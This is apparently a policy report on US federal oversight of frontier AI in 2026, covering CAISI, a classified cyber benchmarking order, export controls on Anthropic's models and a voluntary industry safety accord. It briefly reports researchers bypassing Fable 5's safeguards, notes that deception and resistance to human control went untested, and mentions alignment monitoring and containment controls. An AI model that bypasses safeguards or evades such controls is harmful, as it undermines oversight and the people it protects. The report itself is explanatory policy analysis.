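Arvind Raman then became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was new to government leadership. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier, so he took on CAISI while learning to run the much larger institute that houses it.

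The turnover did not immediately stop CAISI's technical work. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April and GLM-5.2 by July, which suggests that its staff could carry on without a permanent director. The lack of one is more damaging to joint work between agencies, because a temporary head with another full-time job is poorly placed to persuade the NSA to lend scarce experts or to call a company's chief executive when testers need another week.

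### Why the focus is national security

The best argument for CAISI's focus on national security is that the government knows things about it that companies don't. A developer can hire people to test whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but that won't give it access to classified files on nuclear weapons. When the taskforce began, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the institute would bring together the government's national security and AI expertise.

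CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that earlier AI systems usually did one job, while frontier models can help with many. A company may build a model to write ordinary software and find that it can also attack a network, which is another reason to look for dangers that the developer did not intend.

The Trump administration also has a competitive reason for the testing. It wants to know how American models compare with Chinese ones, who is using the Chinese models, and whether they contain security flaws or foreign propaganda. The emphasis on security probably also helped the center survive. Trump's officials changed its name and priorities, but they kept the testing and signed up more companies.

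The 2024 memorandum also directed the institute to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, where appropriate, in its unclassified testing. The focus on national security leaves these harms out. A model that treats job applicants unfairly could harm many people without threatening national security, and OMB's rules would apply only if an agency used it.

Autonomy is a more surprising omission because it could be a national security problem. The 2024 memorandum directed the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested what people could do with the model and whether attackers could hijack it. It did not test whether the model would deceive its users or resist human control without being told to. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on controllability,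 but only to meet their own mission needs.

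## The June 2026 executive order and classified benchmarking

CAISI already had agreements to test models from five leading developers when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order set up a separate process for judging how well AI models can hack and gave the NSA's director the final decision. Within a week, administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, which the order did not require. The order does not require companies to submit to a review, although some press accounts said it did.

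### How Section 3 works

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The three are the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and CISA (acting for Homeland Security). They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that chose to use it would take these steps:

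1. It asks the government whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold.
2. If so, it can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

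The order does not define trusted partners, but Anthropic's initial release of Mythos is one example of what they could do. Anthropic initially held back a full public release and let a limited group of companies and organizations use the model to look for security flaws, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 could give the government access from August 2. It could also offer the government three days instead of 30. The order sets no date for public release, so the developer could release the model to everyone a week or six months after the banks get it. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

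The order treats covered models as both a danger and a tool. Another part of it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The aim is for defenders to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models.

### Who leads, who advises and who decides

| Task | Lead | Consulted | Due |
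|---|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
| Set the threshold for covered models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director, other Defense Department officials | August 1 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
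| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' networks | CISA | OMB, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |

Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the work on the benchmark, and the order does not put any one of them in charge. The NSA's director makes the final decision on the threshold. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director also decides if each model crosses it, but setting the threshold largely determines which models do.

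The order requires consultation with NIST on the benchmark and the framework, but not on the threshold. It never mentions CAISI, which is odd given Commerce Secretary Lutnick's decision to make CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered must "engage the Federal Government", but the order does not specify which office. The developer could end up giving the same model to CAISI under one agreement and to the NSA under another.

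Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI has continued to test models and was reportedly going to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no other part of the government has a legal duty to listen to it. A right to be consulted through NIST does little to change that.

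Treasury is a surprising choice to lead a project on hacking, though it is the lead agency for the financial sector, which has a lot to lose from better cyberattacks. Personal influence probably mattered too. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. One source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". That trust could help a voluntary program, though it may not outlast his time in office.

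### Whether the review is compulsory

Under the order, developers decide whether to take part in a government review of their AI models before public release, and the review can last at most 30 days. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, describes this correctly. Value the Markets' *Recent Changes to AI Model Oversight*, an article for investors, wrongly describes a 30-day review as mandatory.

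In May, Axios mentioned reports that the administration might introduce "pre-clearance" of new models. The final order rules this out with a clause under which nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The legal forum Just Security argues that the president could not have lawfully imposed such a requirement without a new law or an existing power, and the order cites no such power. If that is right, the clause gave up little authority the president already had.

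Critics on the left and right still call the framework a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Fortune (2026) that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Companies do face pressure to take part, because a developer that declines still needs the government's goodwill on exports and contracts. Within two weeks of the order, the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center called chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. That gave rival developers a good reason to cooperate. But the pressure came from other federal powers, and a company that refused early access would not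 be violating the June order.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favorable. It welcomes the benchmark as the groundwork for a future mandatory system and a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, which made developers report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to count, but a small, well-trained model can be better at hacking than a large one, so it makes sense to test hacking ability directly.

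### What a threshold has to settle

The NSA's benchmark tasks and threshold are not public. Any benchmark of this kind requires difficult choices that can change which models are covered.

Benchmark results depend on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten tries and over 99% in 50. An attacker with time and money can keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt per task would make the model look much safer than it is.

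Chance can also affect whether a model near the threshold is covered. If a benchmark had 100 separate tasks and a threshold of 50 successes, a model that would solve 48% of such tasks in the long run would reach the threshold more than a third of the time. The testers could use more tasks, repeat the test, or treat every model near the threshold as covered. The last option is the most cautious but would bring more companies into the process.

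The agencies also have to choose which version of the model to test. Developers can ask about models that are still in development, which gives the government more time, but further training may improve a model after the test. The results also depend on the model's tools, since a model that can run programs and keep notes will usually be better at hacking than one that can only answer questions.

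A fixed threshold will cover more models every year as AI improves. If it comes to cover nearly every new model, the government may have to raise it or find many more testers. The order directs the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, which allows them to update it.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

The order gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to manage the large number of flaws that AI can find.

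The order covers coordinating scans for software flaws, finding and validating the flaws, and deciding which repairs and patches come first. Suppose three companies use AI to scan the same free program, which hundreds of hospitals rely on. All three report the same serious flaw to the program's two volunteer maintainers, who also get dozens of false alarms. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning beforehand, check which flaws are real, and help the maintainers write a fix and get it to the hospitals.

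Setting priorities may be the most useful part. A team that has 1,000 confirmed flaws and can fix 50 a month will need 20 months to fix them all. Fixing them in the order they arrived could leave a hospital exposed for more than a year while the team deals with trivial bugs.

Collecting this information is risky because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to hackers. The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest, since unrepaired flaws can help it break into foreign networks to gather intelligence. The order reduces this problem by putting Treasury in charge and giving the NSA only a consulting role, but Treasury will often need the NSA's advice on which flaws are dangerous.

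The order provides no money of its own for this, but it directs OMB to check whether existing grant programs have funds for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The coordination group the White House announced in July has a similar purpose to the clearinghouse and may be the same body under another name.

### What outsiders know about the framework

The agencies met the August 1 deadline, according to the White House. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details were confidential.

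The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This is broader than the order, which provides for access to covered models. A practical reason for broader access is that the NSA may have to test a model to find out whether it is covered. Still, a company might agree to share its best hacking model but object to sharing all its models.

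Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the group worried secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The lawsuit quickly produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

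The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The short deadline produced a document, much as President Biden's deadlines had, but people outside the process cannot judge its quality.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

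The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary identifies Cairncross as one of the officials. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House gave the Journal a general statement that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

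Officials seem to have made this choice themselves. The order classifies the new benchmarking process but does not restrict CAISI's unclassified tests or mention its publications. It also allows the lead agencies to share their own assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. CAISI had become less open before the order. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation.

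The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that CAISI finished assessing the Chinese model on July 8 and released the assessment on July 17. That month CAISI also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute of another Chinese model. The developer, Moonshot AI, planned to make Kimi K3 downloadable by July 27, so network defenders had at least a little warning.

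Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, since the AI Action Plan calls for reports on them, or they may have approved these two reports individually. By November 8, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research, although NIST issued a draft on testing methods for comment later that month.

### How Congress responded

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on June 26, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency and publish research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

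Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text is less clear. It gives the director the "determination", which most naturally means the decision about the threshold, and it mentions sharing as part of the job of all three lead agencies. If the agencies follow Budd's reading, the NSA will control access to the assessments as well as the threshold decision.

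Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons, by September 1, for blocking CAISI's reports, removing its two leaders and deleting the web page about testing agreements. He was especially concerned about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models. NIST's list of key findings on GLM-5.2 is consistent with those reports. It covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda, which CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models in 2025.

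Both parties sent letters with much the same request, but neither letter required the administration to reply or to let CAISI publish.

### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A realistic test might include unfixed flaws that the government knows about, or a foreign intelligence service's methods. Publishing those tasks would help attackers. It would also let developers train for the test, which is why Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions private.

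Even a summary can help criminals. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 warned defenders about the model, but criminals could also learn from it which free model would help them. The harm was probably small because criminals could try the model themselves. It would be greater if a report described how an unreleased model could get into a common type of network.

These arguments are much weaker for the framework. Companies need to know how to ask for a test, how long it takes, what protections they get and how to dispute a result, and none of this would teach anyone to hack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not use that word for the framework.

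Secrecy may also favor large companies. A small developer without contacts in the White House might not know that its next model is close to the threshold, or how to arrange a test. The agencies could publish the procedure and the number of models tested each year while keeping the tasks secret. They could also let researchers with security clearances check the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on faith in institutions.

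For now, the public learns more about American models from the UK institute than from CAISI. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish. Conner wonders whether the secret framework will stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the public could lose the UK institute's findings as well.

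### The NSA's knowledge and its narrow task

Supporters of NSA leadership can point to the agency's experience, since its staff can compare a model's attack with ones that CAISI's civilian testers may never have seen. Before the order, the NSA could share some of that knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chaired. The order lets the NSA's director set the threshold, and the director has the best access to the secret evidence.

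The drawback is that the NSA, an intelligence agency whose work is mostly secret, now sets a threshold that matters to hospitals, banks and software companies. CISA knows more about what those organizations can realistically defend, but it can only advise on the threshold, and it has a much smaller staff than it had in 2024. NIST has long experience of writing standards with industry but no assigned role in setting the threshold. The two civilian agencies can object if they think the threshold is too high, but the NSA can overrule them.

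The order is also narrow in scope, because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, even though officials reportedly worried about biological weapons when they halted CAISI's reports. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for that danger under its own agreements, but the order doesn't make any official responsible for deciding when a model's biological capabilities are too dangerous.

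## Federal decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the June 2026 order, which made federal reviews of new models voluntary, the Commerce Department used export law, which led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models. This was one of several federal decisions that year about particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These decisions help show whether the government's technical assessments affect what it does. There is more evidence of testing behind the decisions to allow models to be released than behind the decisions to restrict them.

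| Date (2026) | Decision | Who took it | Legal authority | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Designate Anthropic a supply chain risk | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic might interfere with military use of its models |
| April 7 | Warn bank chiefs about Mythos Preview | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell | None needed for a briefing | Such models could help people attack banks |
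| June 12 | Require a license for any foreigner's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| Late June | Ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Office of the National Cyber Director and OSTP | None cited; it was a request | Security concerns about a very capable model |
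| June 26 and 30 | Ease, then lift, the controls on Anthropic | Commerce Department | The same export powers | Adequate safeguards and progress in talks |

### The supply chain designation

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on February 26 Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. The next day, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on March 3.

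This decision is the best documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its internal record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote it three days after the public announcement.

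Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the record contained no explanation of how. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before use, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The department's own security reviews of the company had been favorable. After 18 months of vetting, the department had cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, with the two bans already in place.

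Within days, the General Services Administration and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security followed the president and moved to cut off Claude, although section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over these agencies. An internal State Department message cited the president's wishes as the reason.

On August 27, the district court set aside the designation under section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the other law.

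That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that motive does not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deceptive acts and does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

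The technical facts therefore mattered much more under one law than under the other. The majority's argument is reasonable, since a company could train a new version to behave differently, but that is equally true of any AI supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in its refusal to accept the contract term.

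### The first response to Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 organizations. The same day, Bessent and Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury to warn them of the risk of cyberattacks. A Reuters report on the meeting, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026), relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

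Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, so they did not need a federal test to know about the danger, and it is unclear whether they had one. The meeting also depended partly on luck, because most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other events. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* proposes a regular procedure for such briefings. This would most help smaller banks, which were not at the meeting and have fewer people to defend their systems.

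Agencies had uneven access to Mythos. CAISI was reportedly testing it. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using it, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had designated Anthropic a risk (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). CISA did not have access two weeks after the launch, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It got access only in June, when the National Cyber Director's office had still not set parameters for the model's use, Defense One (2026) reported.

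In mid-April, the federal chief information officer emailed cabinet departments that OMB was setting up protections that would let them begin using Mythos. After the email leaked, an OMB official said that OMB was not giving agencies access and planned no policy change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but a department's technology chief could not have told from them whether to prepare to use Mythos.

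The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain. The department had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would cover software already in use but not obviously a new model released a month after the designation.

### Three days from release to export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive work. Lutnick's letter, which arrived on June 12, required a license before any foreign national could use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

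Most of what the public knows about the hours before the letter comes from unnamed officials. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on June 11 that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The next morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss it. Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick then joined calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A White House official said the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Officials urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily, and he asked for more time and information.

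Anthropic disputes what the findings proved. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It adds that every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable didn't deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

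Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). They may have worried that a bypass that worked on an easy task would also work on a hard one. That is a fair concern about a model already in public use, but testers could have checked whether it was true.

The government did not publish the letter, and accounts of its purpose differ:

- The letter itself cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.
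- An administration official blamed the bypass in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security.
- Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the decision to worries that a group in China already had access to Mythos.
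- The directive may have been ready before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarizes. On June 2, Anthropic had announced 150 more organizations for its program of limited access to Mythos Preview.

All of these could be true, but they call for different evidence and remedies. For example, a better filter would help against a bypass, but not against an untrustworthy partner that already had a version with fewer safeguards.

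The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The law firm also found no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a license for all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

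### Did CAISI's tests matter?

Transformer's July 2026 article found that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But the article concluded that the testing and briefing did not matter much, and attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

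The administration has given a different account on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Kessler said this type of letter does not need their approval.

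Anthropic independently supported the claim that testing took place, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The claim about influence has weaker support. Politico's list of people on the June 12 calls includes nobody from CAISI, but Transformer relied on the same list, so the two articles are not separate evidence. Lutnick and Kessler, who were on the calls, could also have passed on CAISI's findings.

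Kessler's answer leaves out what CAISI concluded. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, but misquoting an agency whose goodwill it needed would have been risky. If CAISI held that view on June 12, Lutnick acted despite a favorable assessment of the safeguards. CAISI could still have advised him that the model was too dangerous if the safeguards failed.

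Transformer is probably right about June 12, though the evidence is thin. Commerce could settle the question fastest by releasing the evaluation. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and say who had prepared them. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked whether Commerce had skipped an interagency process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony addressed a slightly different point, the usual practice for such letters.

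### How the models came back

CAISI's role in the reopening was clearer. Axios reported that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit in France. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. It also blocked a larger number of harmless requests from programmers.

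On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with federal testers.

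The tests' contribution is hard to judge. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so the tests may have supported a decision Bessent and Wiles already wanted. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune, but that explanation is too vague to show what standard the model had met.

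### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Cairncross's office and OSTP asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware described the call as a warning not to release the model without approval.

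OpenAI publicly confirmed the request on June 26. In its announcement, it said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Altman told employees more directly in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. The first group was to have 20 partners.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said the administration gave the company a green light in early July. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

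The official was right about the June order, but Commerce had just shown that it could use export law instead. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

Of these decisions, the handling of GPT-5.6 looks most like a working system, because the model was tested before its general release and OpenAI's engineers answered questions. But the evidence that CAISI had influence is mainly one unnamed source and the order of events. In June, Altman had told employees he hoped the general release would follow the limited one by a couple of weeks, and it did. The tests may have reassured officials, but they do not seem to have changed the schedule.

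### Who should decide

Some people would find it acceptable for senior officials to make these choices. CAISI can estimate how well a model finds software flaws, but no test can settle how much disruption to customers and allies is worth accepting to keep the model from a foreign military. That is a political judgment, and voters can hold a president responsible for it. The appeals court took a similar view of the supply chain designation, finding that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials who believed that a public model was helping attackers also could not wait for a month-long study.

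This defense works only if technical advice reaches the people who decide. The record in the supply chain case contained almost no such advice. Officials seem to have had some in June, but the public knows the NSA's view only through an unnamed official, and there is no public statement of CAISI's view. The decision makers also disagreed about who should be involved. According to Axios' sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury was doing too much, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set in law, with clear rules and decisions based on technical grounds.

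The agencies' conflicting treatment of Anthropic is better evidence of a coordination failure than politicians making the final decisions. Defense Department lawyers argued in court that the company was a security risk while the NSA used its most powerful model. The Treasury ended all use of Anthropic's products in March but was negotiating for access to Mythos by April. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, then restricted the model three days after release because of a weakness in those safeguards.

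Some of this can be defended. The NSA could reasonably trust a model to scan a network for flaws but not to guide a weapon, which is more dangerous, and new evidence can turn up after a launch. But the difference in danger supports a narrower restriction than the one Hegseth imposed, and the district court found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

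## The Super Intelligence Force and CAISSI's ties to the White House

By the end of summer 2026, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office had each led at least one decision about frontier models, and they did not always agree on who should be involved. In the fall, the White House tried to bring this work together. AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29, and on October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal effort. By early December the force had commissioned a report and agreed on dates with the companies, but it had no legal power of its own over companies or agencies.

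### What the companies promised

The voluntary accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, Musk's AI developer, in place of SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies that had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI in May. Microsoft was, but it did not sign the accord.

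According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers how companies supervise themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight. This resembles financial reporting, where a company's staff check the accounts, an outside firm audits them and a committee of the board reviews the result. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who helps oversee the accord, knows that system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Financial auditors work from shared accounting rules, and the law punishes companies that publish false accounts, but AI auditors have no comparable rules yet.

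Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the White House event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

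### The deadlines set in December

For two months the administration did not explain how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. On December 3, members of the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the first dates, which a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
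|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

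The dates are an improvement because an outsider can at least ask on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But companies can easily meet them without changing much. A company that started on December 3 had four weeks to choose an auditor, which is enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to examine a frontier model.

The order of the steps is also a little odd. Auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so they may have little to review at their first meetings.

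If each company writes its own minimum standards, two companies could both pass an audit while taking very different risks. One might require a person to approve every action a test model takes on the open internet, while the other might only require staff to read the logs the next morning. The announced dates also set no deadline for giving the auditors' findings to the government or the public. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", and a company that missed a date would face no penalty under it.

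### Who leads the force

Clayton chairs the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, names three other members and says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The four officials have very different powers, and two of them have disputes with companies they are supposed to work with.

| Official | Main job | Other dealings with AI |
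|---|---|---|
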